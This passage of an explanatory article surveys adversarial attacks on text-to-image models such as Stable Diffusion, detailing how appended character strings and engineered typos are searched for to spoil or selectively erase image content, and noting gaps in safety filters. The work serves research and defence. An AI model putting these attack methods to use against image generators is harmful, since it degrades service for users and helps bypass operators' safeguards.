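# Availability and integrity attacks on text-to-image models: spoiling the picture and bypassing the safety filter

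## How a text-to-image system works and what availability and integrity mean

A text-to-image model generates images from a written description, called the prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on attacking and protecting these models and found that most of it concerns Stable Diffusion, which is open-source and widely used.

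Suppose a user asks for a red ball on green grass under a blue sky, but a letter or two in the prompt is wrong, by accident or because somebody tampered with it, and the system returns a lawn with no ball. An attack that causes this kind of failure can be called an availability attack. An attack that gets a prompt through the operator's safety checks and produces a forbidden picture, such as a gory scene, can be called an integrity attack. These names are not settled. Plainer ones are degradation attack, for making the generator fail at a legitimate request, and filter bypass, for getting an image that the safety measures exist to prevent.

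In computer security, availability means that authorised users get timely and reliable service, and integrity means that nobody has improperly altered a system or its outputs. Whether these terms suit attacks on image generators is open to dispute. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev (2025) classifies bypassing an owner's restrictions on a generative model under misuse rather than integrity.

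### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A prompt passes through a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder.

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns them into a set of vectors called an embedding. Early versions of Stable Diffusion took this encoder from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with their captions. The training made the vectors of an image and its caption point in similar directions and pushed the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. (Rombach and colleagues had used another encoder, trained together with the denoising network.) A spelling mistake can damage the embedding. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world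 Attacks*, explain that changing single characters can break a familiar word into several unrelated tokens, whose vectors then replace the word's vector.

Generation then starts from a grid of random numbers. The denoising network estimates how much of the grid is noise, the program removes part of that noise, and the cycle repeats. Rombach and colleagues used 250 such steps when they compared their text-to-image model with its rivals. To train the network, developers add known amounts of noise to real images and adjust the network until its estimates come close to the noise they added. The grid is a compressed form of the picture, called a latent representation. In Rombach and colleagues' model, each side of the grid was an eighth as long as the side of the picture, so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels corresponded to a grid of 32 by 32. Working on the smaller grid greatly reduces the computation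 needed for each step.

The text influences every one of these steps through a mechanism called cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each location in the grid supplies a query vector (a row of Q), and each token of the prompt supplies a key and a value (rows of K and V). The dimension of the query and key vectors is d. The better a location's query matches a token's key, the more that token's value contributes to the location. If the embedding no longer contains a usable vector for "ball", no location can use one.

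Classifier-free guidance, a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, makes the text count for more. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt's embedding c and once with an empty prompt ∅. For Stable Diffusion, Zhang and colleagues write the combined estimate as

ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + α · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)], with α greater than 1,

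where z is the current state of the grid and ε the estimated noise. At α = 1 the empty-prompt terms would cancel out. Larger values exaggerate whatever difference the prompt makes, and they do so for a damaged prompt as much as for a sound one. If a misspelling has moved c away from balls, guidance pulls the picture harder towards the wrong content.

After the last step, the decoder turns the grid into a full-size picture in a single pass. It does not use the prompt, so the grid already determines whether the picture contains the ball.

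Not all newer generators work this way. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model. OpenAI classes it as autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. A weakness in Stable Diffusion's text encoder may not exist in such a system.

### Where the safety measures sit

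An operator can check the prompt before generation begins, using software that classifies the text and refuses or rewrites a request that breaks the rules. The operator can also check the finished image before the user gets it. Both checks are called safety filters.

Developers can also modify the model itself, changing its parameters or internal features so that it produces harmless pictures even when a user asks for forbidden ones. Or they can remove explicit material from the training data before training begins.

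Stable Diffusion came with a filter that checked the finished image. Its developers documented it so poorly that Rando, Paleka and colleagues had to reverse-engineer it to learn what it covered, in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). The filter was meant to stop sexual content and did not check for violence or gore. An attacker therefore didn't have to bypass it to get a gory picture from that version, which complicates any count of how often attackers "defeated" the filter.

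Commercial services now use several checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, of September 2026, describes a language model that screens each request before it reaches the image generator. A second model inspects all text and images going into the generator, and then the picture coming out. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it wrote to provoke forbidden images. For one of the product's two models, 77.0% of these prompts led to a permissible picture, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that no check caught. OpenAI cautions that ordinary users send such prompts at a very different rate, so the 1.09% figure does not estimate how often the system fails in everyday use.

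### One prompt, many pictures

A random number generator produces the starting noise from a number called the seed. In Stable Diffusion, the text embedding and the seed determine the picture. With the same prompt and a new seed, the ball moves, changes size or occasionally doesn't appear. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the model as a probability distribution p(x|c), the chance of each image x given the text c. On this view, an attack succeeds when it shifts the distribution.

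One bad picture is weak evidence of such a shift. If a generator leaves out the ball in one picture out of ten even when the prompt is spelled correctly, a set of 15 pictures has a 79% chance of including at least one without a ball (1 − 0.9¹⁵). A single picture without a ball therefore wouldn't show that a misspelling caused the omission. A fair test compares many pictures from each version of the prompt. Gao and colleagues typically generated 15 per prompt. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, generated 10 per prompt. For their side-by-side illustrations, they used the same seed with and without the attack, which removes one source of chance variation.

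For filter bypass, by contrast, a single forbidden picture is a breach, whatever other seeds would produce. Measuring how often breaches happen still requires repeated runs.

### Measuring whether the picture matches the prompt

Nobody wants to inspect thousands of pictures by hand, so most studies use the CLIP score. CLIP has an image encoder besides its text encoder, and both give vectors in the same space. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector v and the text's vector t:

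CLIP score = cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the prompt has the vector (1, 0) and a good picture has the vector (3, 10), the score is 3 / √109, or about 0.29. A picture with the vector (2, 10) matches the prompt less well and scores 2 / √104, or about 0.20.

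A score of 0.29 is not poor, even though the scale ends at 1. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), who proposed the measure for judging image captions in *CLIPScore*, generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4. They multiplied the cosine by 2.5 to spread the values over the range 0 to 1, and set negative values to zero. Other researchers multiply by 100 or leave the cosine as it is, so readers have to check which scale a paper uses. When Zhuang and colleagues added a five-character word to a prompt for a black bicycle against a brick wall, the average score over ten pictures fell from 0.293 to 0.217. The table converts that result to the other scales.

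| Scale | Original prompt | With the added word |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine, as in Zhuang and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.217 |
| Cosine × 100, as in Gao and colleagues | 29.3 | 21.7 |
| Cosine × 2.5, as in Hessel and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.54 |

A test of degradation has to use the original prompt as the text in the formula, because that prompt describes what the user wanted. A picture of a robot might match a garbled prompt very well and still be useless to someone who asked for a bicycle.

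Hessel and colleagues tested the score on pairs of captions for the same photograph, one correct and one with a single wrong noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" in place of "bicycle". The correct caption scored higher in 87.2% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the score failed to detect about one error in eight. This test used captions of photographs, while attack studies score generated pictures. Judging Stable Diffusion with CLIP is also somewhat circular, because early versions of Stable Diffusion contain CLIP's own text encoder. An attacker who searches for prompts that confuse one copy of CLIP may find prompts that distort the score without spoiling the picture. To reduce that risk, Gao and colleagues built their attack with one version of CLIP and scored the results with another.

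The CLIP score measures fidelity, which is how closely the image matches the prompt. Fidelity is separate from visual quality, which is how sharp or realistic the image looks. If the prompt requests a ball, a crisp photograph of an empty lawn has high visual quality but low fidelity, while a smeared picture with a recognisable red ball has high fidelity but low visual quality. The phrase "impairing generation quality" could describe a loss of either, but the studies of degradation attacks mostly concern fidelity. Gao and colleagues say explicitly that they wanted high-quality images that depart from the prompt, and they note that an attack on image quality would have needed a different objective.

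Visual quality is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a batch of generated images with those of real ones; lower is better. A batch of beautiful pictures can have an excellent FID even if they show the wrong thing. Rombach and colleagues lowered their text-to-image model's FID from 23.31 to 12.63 by switching on classifier-free guidance. In *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025) say that guidance improves both visual quality and agreement with the prompt, which they count as separate benefits, but that it often makes the pictures less varied. Ho and Salimans, as well as Rombach and colleagues, call visual quality "fidelity".

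### What attackers know and what they want

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters, and so can calculate how a small change in the prompt would change the output and search in the most promising direction. An attacker with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs and has to learn by trial and error, as Gao and colleagues did.

Some attacks fall between white-box and black-box access. Zhuang and colleagues used the parameters of the CLIP text encoder to search for their five characters without running the rest of Stable Diffusion. An earlier attack by other researchers had needed 10,000 queries to the generator for each success. Zhang and colleagues classify the method as white-box, but gray-box, which Vassilev lists alongside white-box and black-box, seems a better fit for an attacker who has only one of several components. The distinction matters in practice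 because developers often build a public encoder into a product whose other parts they keep secret.

Attacks can also be untargeted, where the attacker accepts any wrong output, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular one. Zhuang and colleagues tried both on a prompt for a snake and a young man. The untargeted attack changed the picture in whatever way moved it away from the request, while the targeted attack removed the man and left the snake. Zhang and colleagues use "targeted" more narrowly, for attacks that get forbidden images past a system's safeguards, so removing the man would not count because it bypassed no safeguard.

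## Changing the picture with five added characters

In 2023, Zhuang and colleagues presented a short study at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR, showing that five added characters could change what Stable Diffusion drew. The attacker uses only the CLIP text encoder and may append one five-character word to the prompt, which doesn't have to mean anything. The user's own words stay the same, so a person who read the altered prompt would still know what picture to make.

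The set-up only makes sense if someone other than the user can change the prompt, for example by tampering with an app that passes it on. A user who deliberately typed the extra word would spoil only their own picture.

### Searching with the encoder alone

Other attackers had to generate pictures to find out whether an altered prompt worked. In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) looked for four tokens that would make Stable Diffusion produce dogs when put in front of a prompt such as "a picture of a mountain". For every candidate, they generated images and ran an image classifier on them to measure their progress. They stopped after 10,000 candidate prompts, or sooner if 3,000 in a row brought no progress. The 10,000 queries that people quote for this attack are therefore a maximum, and a successful search could take fewer. The method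 is still slow, since Maus and colleagues note that testing one prompt on as few as five outputs of a large model can take several minutes.

Zhuang and colleagues avoided this cost by comparing texts instead of pictures. If x is the original prompt, x′ the prompt with the extra word and τ the text encoder, their attacker looks for the word that gives

min cos(τ(x), τ(x′)).

This is the same cosine as in the CLIP score, but between two text embeddings. The lower the value, the less the encoder's output for the altered prompt resembles its output for the original. The generator receives only the encoder's output from the prompt, so a large enough change in that output should change the picture. Zhuang and colleagues call the attack query-free because the search never queries the generator.

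An attacker who searches without generating images optimises a substitute for the real goal, and can't tell whether a given word has spoiled the picture until someone generates it. In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues generated an image at each step of the search, which takes more computation. They checked with a classifier whether the image still showed the right object, and used the gradients of the whole system to choose better words. Their additions were ordinary words. For example, "A photo of a silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather with the outline of a salmon. They tested all 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and reported success rates of 91.1% for short prompts and 81.2% for long ones, where success meant that the classifier no longer recognised the object. This attack requires the parameters of the generator as well as those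 of the encoder.

### Three ways to find the word

The 94 visible ASCII characters can form about 7.3 billion five-character strings (94⁵), too many to try one by one. Zhuang and colleagues compared three faster ways to search them.

The gradient-based search uses projected gradient descent (PGD). A gradient shows which small change to the input would lower the cosine fastest. But characters are discrete, so a "k" can't be moved slightly towards an "m". The method therefore searches over continuous values and then converts the result back into text, which can undo some of its progress.

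A greedy search needs no gradients. It picks the character that lowers the cosine similarity most, keeps it, and moves on to the next. This is quick, but the encoder reads tokens rather than single characters, so a character that seems useless alone may have a large effect when combined with a later one. A greedy search can easily miss such combinations.

The third method, a genetic algorithm, computes the cosine for each word in a population of candidates, keeps the words with the lowest values, and makes new candidates by randomly mutating them. After many rounds, the word with the lowest cosine becomes the attack. Because the method evaluates whole words, it can find characters that only work in combination. The greedy and genetic searches need only the encoder's output, so an attacker who could run the encoder could use them without seeing its parameters.

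### Erasing one chosen object

To remove the young man from a picture and leave the snake beside him, the attacker has to know which parts of the embedding have to do with young men. Zhuang and colleagues call these parts "steerable key dimensions" and find them with example sentences:

1. The attacker writes n pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence includes the object and the other describes the same scene without it. A pair might be "a bird in the sky and a young man" and "a bird in the sky".
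2. The encoder turns both sentences into embeddings, and the attacker subtracts the second from the first. This gives a difference dᵢ for each pair i.
3. In every dimension j, the attacker looks only at the sign of the difference. Each pair casts a vote of +1 if the object raised the value and −1 if it lowered it.
4. The attacker adds up the votes. If the absolute value of the sum exceeds ε · n, where ε is a chosen threshold, the dimension counts as a key dimension and gets a 1 in a mask m. All other dimensions get a 0.
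5. The search for the five characters then runs as before, but on the masked embeddings: min cos(m ⊙ τ(x), m ⊙ τ(x′)), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

In formula form, mⱼ = 1 if |Σᵢ sign(dᵢⱼ)| > ε · n, and mⱼ = 0 otherwise.

Zhuang and colleagues used 10 pairs and ε = 0.9, so the absolute sum of the signs had to exceed 9. If nine signs are +1 and one is −1, the sum is 8 and the dimension fails. All ten signs must therefore agree, which is stricter than "90 per cent agreement" would suggest. If the signs were coin tosses, all ten would agree in one dimension out of 512, so few dimensions enter the mask by chance. However, the sentence with the object is normally the longer of the two, so a dimension that consistently reacts to the extra phrase, whatever the phrase describes, would also pass.

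The mask makes the search ignore the other dimensions, but it does not keep them from changing. The objective does not penalise a word that removes the young man and also spoils the snake, so only the experiment can show whether the rest of the picture survives.

(The paper's abstract links the key dimensions to the untargeted attack. The method section makes clear that they belong to the targeted one.)

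### The effect on the pictures

Zhuang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 10 images for each of 20 prompts. As a control, they also added random five-character words to the prompts. The table gives the average CLIP scores as plain cosines; lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Word added to the prompt | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | 0.229 |
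| Random characters | 0.271 | 0.223 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 | 0.204 |
| Gradient-based search | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| Genetic search | 0.203 | 0.186 |

Scores can be compared only within a column, because the two columns measure how well the picture matches different texts. The untargeted attack's score uses the original prompt, while the targeted attack's score uses "This is a photo of" followed by the name of the object to be erased. The targeted column starts lower because of this difference in text, not because of the attack's strength.

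The random characters are the most useful control in the study, because any unfamiliar string at the end of a prompt might disturb the picture a little. They lowered the untargeted score by 0.006. The genetic search lowered it by 0.074, about twelve times as much, so nearly all of the effect comes from the choice of characters. The greedy search lowered the score less than a third as much as the genetic search did. In the targeted attack, the gradient-based and genetic searches performed almost equally well.

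The targeted scores show that the object faded from the pictures, but they do not measure what happened to everything else. Zhuang and colleagues rely on example images to support their claim that the attack leaves other content largely alone. In one, the snake remains and the man is gone. A second score for the content that was supposed to stay would have tested the claim directly.

Erasing one chosen object is also a different kind of harm from general disruption. The user receives a normal-looking picture that is missing an object an attacker chose to remove, so "availability" is an awkward name for this version of the attack. Researchers have since also used the attack as a baseline in tests of safety filters.

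### The WALL-E check

The average score for the prompt describing a black bicycle against a brick wall fell from 0.293 to 0.217. The added characters might have combined with the word "wall" to form something like WALL-E, the robot in a 2008 animated film. In that case, the encoder's response would be reasonable, since the name appeared in its training captions, and the result would be little evidence of a general weakness.

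Zhuang and colleagues tested the obvious explanations of this sort with other versions of the prompt. The average scores stayed between 0.285 and 0.297, level with the original, so an accidental reference to the film doesn't explain the drop. The test covered only one prompt, and it rules out some explanations but doesn't identify the actual cause.

### Why a word at the end can outweigh the rest

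In this attack, the prompt still contains the word "bicycle", correctly spelled. The failure is therefore harder to explain than one caused by a misspelling, where the encoder no longer receives the word.

*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides a partial explanation. CLIP's text encoder is auto-regressive, so the vector for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A word appended to the prompt therefore cannot change the vectors for "black" or "bicycle", but it can change the vector for a special marker that closes every prompt. Because the marker comes after all the user's words, its vector summarizes the whole text.

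Yi and colleagues tested how much this summary matters in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They took 1,000 pairs of prompts and swapped the closing markers' vectors within each pair, so that the words of "a blue bird", for example, came with the summary of "a brown chair". The pictures tended to follow the summary, especially in their shapes, though some information from the words also came through. An attacker who can only write at the end of a prompt can therefore affect its most influential vector. Yi and colleagues did not study attacks, so this account of the five-character word is an inference from their results. Gao and colleagues argue that the encoder is not the only weak part of the system.

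The same experiments help to explain why the pictures stay sharp. Yi and colleagues found that the prompt influences the picture mostly in the early denoising steps, when the overall shapes appear. The network later fills in details such as texture, mainly from the emerging image itself. If the altered summary has produced the shape of some other object by then, the remaining steps render that object as sharply as they would have rendered a bicycle. The attack therefore lowers fidelity, but there is no reason to expect it to lower visual quality.

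### What 20 prompts can show

Zhuang and colleagues called their work a pilot study, and it was small, with only 20 prompts. Ten images per prompt give a fair idea of how one prompt behaves with different seeds, but generating more images from the same prompts wouldn't show how other prompts behave.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025), a later study, allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty. It measured CLIP scores on a large set of photo captions under a related attack, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.058. If scores for the 20 prompts vary as much, the choice of prompts would typically shift their average by about 0.013 (0.058 / √20). The fall of 0.074 is far larger, so chance is unlikely to explain the main result. The gap of 0.023 between the genetic and the gradient-based search could more easily be due to chance.

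Whether the effect is equally large for other prompts is a separate matter. Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CAHS-Attack*, ran the attack again on the same version of Stable Diffusion with prompts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 50 images per class. For short prompts of the form "A photo of [object]", they obtained these averages:

- 0.279 without an attack
- 0.276 with the greedy search
- 0.263 with the gradient-based search
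- 0.257 with the genetic search

The three searches ranked in the same order as in the pilot study, but the genetic search now lowered the score by only 0.022, less than a third of the original reduction. For long, detailed prompts, it had no effect on the average score, which was 0.318 with and without the attack. With the gradient-based search, the average was slightly higher, at 0.325.

These results need some caution, because Xia and colleagues ran the older attack as a competitor to their own and don't specify the settings they gave it. They also report that Du and colleagues' method lowered the score only from 0.279 to 0.269 on short prompts, although Du and colleagues had counted 91.1% of their short-prompt attacks as successes. Both findings could be correct, since a picture of a feather shaped like a salmon may fool a classifier and still match the words "silver salmon" fairly well.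 But a poorly tuned rerun would produce the same discrepancy, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The query-free method failed on the long prompts, and an attacker who never looks at a picture would not notice. The genetic search reduced the cosine similarity between the original and altered texts to 0.797, which counts as progress by the search's criterion, but the pictures matched the prompts as well as before. Xia and colleagues suggest that long prompts contain redundant information that protects their meaning.

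FID (lower is better) doesn't clarify matters. In the rerun, the genetic search raised it from 18.5 to 31.3 for short prompts but lowered it from 18.0 to 16.6 for long ones. A batch of sharp images can also have a worse FID if they show the wrong objects. Xia and colleagues read a higher FID as a sign of either poorer images or wrong content.

Restricting the attack to the end of the prompt appears to matter more than the idea of attacking the encoder. Xia and colleagues' own method, which changes three characters inside the prompt and appends three more, lowered the score to 0.149 on short prompts. The three appended characters alone gave 0.259, while the three changes inside the prompt alone gave 0.163. However, changes inside a short prompt can damage the name of the object itself, which makes them more drastic than adding a word.

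Abad Rocamora and colleagues also moved the attack inside the prompt. They kept Zhuang and colleagues' objective and likewise used only the text encoder, but edited single characters in captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Without further rules, the search turned "bear" into "beer" and "stop" into "shop". A generator that then draws a beer has followed the altered prompt correctly, so the picture doesn't show a failure of the model. They therefore banned edits that create new English words. Appending a string of nonsense avoids this problem because it leaves the original request unchanged.

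With the ban in place, editing one character lowered the average score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.315 to 0.275, and editing two lowered it to 0.230. For SDXL, a larger version with two text encoders, two edits lowered the score from 0.319 to 0.247. The scores come from a different CLIP model from the ones attacked. Of the first five captions illustrated for SDXL, two produced pictures that had nothing in common with the originals, while the other three produced pictures that still matched at least in part. An average drop of about 0.07 can therefore come from a minority of pictures that fail completely and others that are only partly wrong.

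## Ordinary spelling errors as a test of the whole generator

People often misspell words, but they are unlikely to end a prompt with a meaningless five-character word by accident. In June 2023, Gao and colleagues studied whether ordinary spelling errors could also make a generator draw the wrong thing. Their attacker may only alter words already in the prompt, and judges each alteration by the finished pictures. The method therefore tests the text encoder and the denoising process together, whereas Zhuang and colleagues searched using only the encoder.

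When Zhang and colleagues surveyed papers published up to June 2024, they knew of no black-box attack other than this study's that was meant to spoil the images produced from ordinary requests.

### Errors a person could make

Gao and colleagues allow three types of error:

- **Typos.** The attacker inserts, drops, swaps or replaces letters, so that "grass" might become "grsas".
- **Look-alike characters.** A character that resembles the right one takes its place, as when "ball" becomes "ba11" with two digits.
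- **Sound-alike spellings.** The new spelling is pronounced like the old one, as when "blue" becomes "blew".

The restriction is meant to keep the meaning of the request the same. Someone who reads "a red ball on green grsas" still knows what to draw, so a generator that draws something else has failed.

Look-alike characters fit this description less well than the others. A writer can accidentally hit the zero key above the letter O, but two digits in the middle of "ball" look more like a scanning error or a deliberate trick.

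If c is the original prompt and c′ the misspelled one, the attacker looks for

max D(p(x|c′), p(x|c)), subject to d(c, c′) ≤ ε.

Here D measures how far apart the two distributions of images are, d counts the changes to the text, and ε is the maximum number of changes allowed. Without this limit, the attacker could replace the prompt with a different one.

Gao and colleagues measure the size of a change by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The distance from "red" to "read" is 1. The distance from "grass" to "grsas" is 2, even though a typist would consider it one error, because Levenshtein distance has no separate operation for swapping letters.

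### Comparing two sets of pictures

Nobody can write down p(x|c) for a real generator, so the attacker has to generate some pictures from each prompt and estimate D from them. Gao and colleagues tried four ways of estimating D.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares pictures with pictures. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with N pictures y from the original prompt and N pictures y′ from the altered one, the attacker maximises

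(1/N²) Σᵢⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) + (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ k(y′ᵢ, y′ⱼ) − (2/N²) Σᵢⱼ k(yᵢ, y′ⱼ),

where k is a function that gives the similarity of two pictures. The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sets. Suppose pictures within each set have an average similarity of 0.8. If pictures from different sets are equally similar, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0, and the misspelling has made no measurable difference. If the similarity between the sets is only 0.5, the result rises to 0.6.

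MMD does not use the prompt. If a misspelling turned photographs of a red ball into watercolours of a red ball, MMD could rise even though every picture still showed what the user asked for.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares how probable each picture is under two prompts. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, averaged over the pictures from one prompt. Suppose, for simplicity, that pictures differ only in whether they contain a ball, and that the correct spelling gives a ball 90% of the time and the misspelling 20%. Averaging over the misspelling's pictures gives a divergence of 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. It would be 0 if the misspelling changed nothing.

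A diffusion model doesn't output the probability of its pictures, so Gao and colleagues worked with two bounds on the divergence, KL-1 and KL-2. The usual way to bound a picture's probability is to add noise to the picture and measure how badly the denoising network estimates that noise.

KL-1 guided the search poorly, and two general properties of such bounds would explain why. First, the network's error gives only an upper bound on how improbable a picture is, so an attacker can raise the bound without raising the divergence. Second, the error may depend little on the prompt, because the network can estimate much of the noise from the picture itself. A misspelling could then ruin the picture while barely changing the bound. Yi and colleagues' finding that the text matters mostly in the early denoising steps supports this second explanation.

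Computing the network's error also requires access to the network, which a customer of a commercial service doesn't have. MMD needs only finished pictures and a way to compare them.

The last estimate is a two-sample t-test on CLIP scores. The attacker scores both sets of pictures against the original prompt and checks whether the second set scores lower than chance would explain. In its standard form, the test statistic is

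t = (m − m′) / √(s²/N + s′²/N),

where m and m′ are the average scores of the two sets, and s and s′ their standard deviations. With 15 pictures per prompt, averages of 28 and 24 on the scale that runs to 100, and standard deviations of 3, t is about 3.7. If the scores were twice as spread out, the same difference of 4 points would give a t of only about 1.8. The attacker therefore prefers a misspelling that spoils the pictures reliably over one that spoils a few of them badly.

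Unlike MMD, this measure rises only when the pictures match the user's request less closely. A switch from photographs to watercolours would barely raise it as long as the ball stayed red and the grass green.

### Finding a damaging error

The attacker cannot try every misspelling. The prompt "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky" has 33 letters, which allow 825 replacements of one letter and 330,000 combinations of two. For each candidate, the attacker would have to generate a fresh set of pictures. Gao and colleagues use a greedy search instead:

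1. The attacker deletes each word in turn, generates pictures from the shortened prompt and measures how far they depart from the originals. If the pictures change most when "ball" is missing, "ball" goes to the top of the ranking. A word such as "under" will probably end up near the bottom.
2. The attacker makes five random misspellings of the top word, generates pictures for each, and keeps the misspelling with the largest effect.
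3. With that misspelling in place, the attacker moves to the next word in the ranking and tries another five. The search continues down the list as long as the edit budget allows.

The example prompt has ten words, so the ranking takes ten queries. Misspelling one word brings the total to 15, and misspelling a second brings it to 20. Each query is one prompt, so if each prompt produces 15 pictures, a search of 20 queries needs 300 pictures.

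This is still far fewer than the 10,000 candidate prompts that Maus and colleagues allowed. Their goal was harder, though, because they wanted the generator to draw a particular object, and an attacker who accepts any wrong picture has many more ways to succeed.

The search can miss the most damaging misspellings. Deleting a word shows how much the picture depends on it, but not how easily a misspelling of that word would spoil the picture. The generator may handle errors in a common word well if the captions in its training data contained the same errors. Five random attempts are also a small sample, so a second run could find a worse misspelling. A more thorough search might therefore do more damage than this small search did.

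Chance can exaggerate the measured damage when the attacker picks the most damaging of five attempts. If none of the five misspellings had any effect and the CLIP scores of single pictures had a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of the five averages, with 15 pictures each, would still be expected to fall about 0.9 points below the true value. Scoring new pictures from the chosen prompt would remove this bias.

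### The effect on Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion with four sets of 100 prompts. ChatGPT wrote one set. Sources for the others include LAION-COCO, a collection of captioned images, and DiffusionDB, which Zhang and colleagues describe as 14 million Stable Diffusion images made from real users' prompts. Real prompts matter in a study of everyday errors because they can differ a good deal from tidy captions.

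With typos as the type of error and the t-test as the objective, the prompts written by ChatGPT gave these averages:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| CLIP score (cosine × 100), original prompt | 27.61 |
| CLIP score (cosine × 100), misspelled prompt | 23.21 |
| Character edits per prompt | 2.92 |
| Queries per prompt | 19.43 |
| Success according to human raters | 84.34% |

An average of about three character edits corresponds to one or two typing mistakes. The attack uses close to 20 queries, the number needed when the attacker misspells two words in a ten-word prompt.

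To compute the success rate, people look at pictures from both versions of the prompt and decide whether each one matches the original text. If N₁ pictures from the original prompt match it, and N₂ pictures from the misspelled prompt match it, the score for that prompt is

(N₁ − N₂) / N₁.

Suppose 14 of 15 pictures match the prompt when it is spelled correctly, and 2 of 15 when it is misspelled. The score is (14 − 2)/14, or about 86%. Dividing by N₁, here 14, gives the attacker no credit for pictures the generator would have spoiled anyway.

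A score of 84.34% is therefore not the share of prompts on which the attack worked. It could mean that nearly every prompt lost most of its good pictures, or that most prompts lost all of theirs and a few lost none. In the first case, a user could often get a good picture by generating a few more, but in the second this would rarely help.

Gao and colleagues report a success rate of at least 75%, but one of their results tables contains values of about 70%. The attack is effective at either rate, but the lower figure is the right one to quote as the minimum.

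According to the human ratings, the pictures lost most of their agreement with the prompts, but the average CLIP score fell by only 4.40 points, or 16%. This is partly because CLIP can give a partial match a moderate score. A picture of a green lawn under a blue sky still has much in common with the prompt about the red ball, but a person who has to decide whether it matches will probably say no. CLIP scores also occupy a narrow range in practice, as Hessel and colleagues found, so a drop of a few points can be large.

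On the plain cosine scale, the score falls from 0.276 to 0.232. Zhuang and colleagues' strongest search lowered the average from 0.277 to 0.203 in their pilot study. The studies used different prompts, so these figures don't establish which attack is stronger, even though the starting values are almost identical.

The attacker needs only finished pictures, so the method can also be used on systems whose parameters are secret. Gao and colleagues included a case study on DALL·E 2, an earlier commercial generator from OpenAI. A case study can show that the problem isn't confined to Stable Diffusion, but it can't reliably establish how often DALL·E 2 fails.

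### Sharp pictures of the wrong thing

Gao and colleagues intended the attack to lower fidelity, not visual quality. The t-test objective suits this aim because it rewards pictures that fit the original text poorly. Blurring a picture doesn't help the attacker if CLIP still scores it as a good match for the text.

Their results don't show that spelling errors make pictures blurred, distorted or less realistic. Neither the CLIP score nor the human ratings of how well the picture matches the text measure these defects.

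Sharp pictures of the wrong thing are hard to detect automatically, because software that checks only whether a picture is sharp and realistic would not flag them. The operator would have to compare the picture with what the user meant, which the system can infer only from the misspelled prompt.

### How often a random typo does harm

All of these errors can occur without an attacker. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *ProTIP* that researchers call such changes "attacks" even when they represent harmless human mistakes. Developers can also run into the problem without looking for it. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026), a paper on a method for fine-tuning image generators, includes misspelled prompts among the failures of both the original model and its fine-tuned versions.

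A search for damaging errors is weak evidence of how often ordinary errors do damage. Gao and colleagues pick the worst of the misspellings they try, and they report in an appendix that many of their handmade edits did not fool the model. A single random typo is much less likely to do damage than an average from the search would suggest.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues estimated this risk. They define a prompt's robustness as the probability that a random misspelling leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged. To measure it, they took captions from the MS-COCO photo collection and misspelled a set proportion of the words, usually 10%. In a caption of about ten words, that means one misspelled word, such as "daog" for "dog". They chose at random whether to insert, replace, swap or delete letters, or to simulate hitting a neighbouring key.

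For each misspelling, they generated pictures and compared their CLIP scores with those of pictures from the correct caption, again with a two-sample test. They did this in up to five stages, stopping early if the difference was already clear after one stage or if a difference had become very unlikely to emerge.

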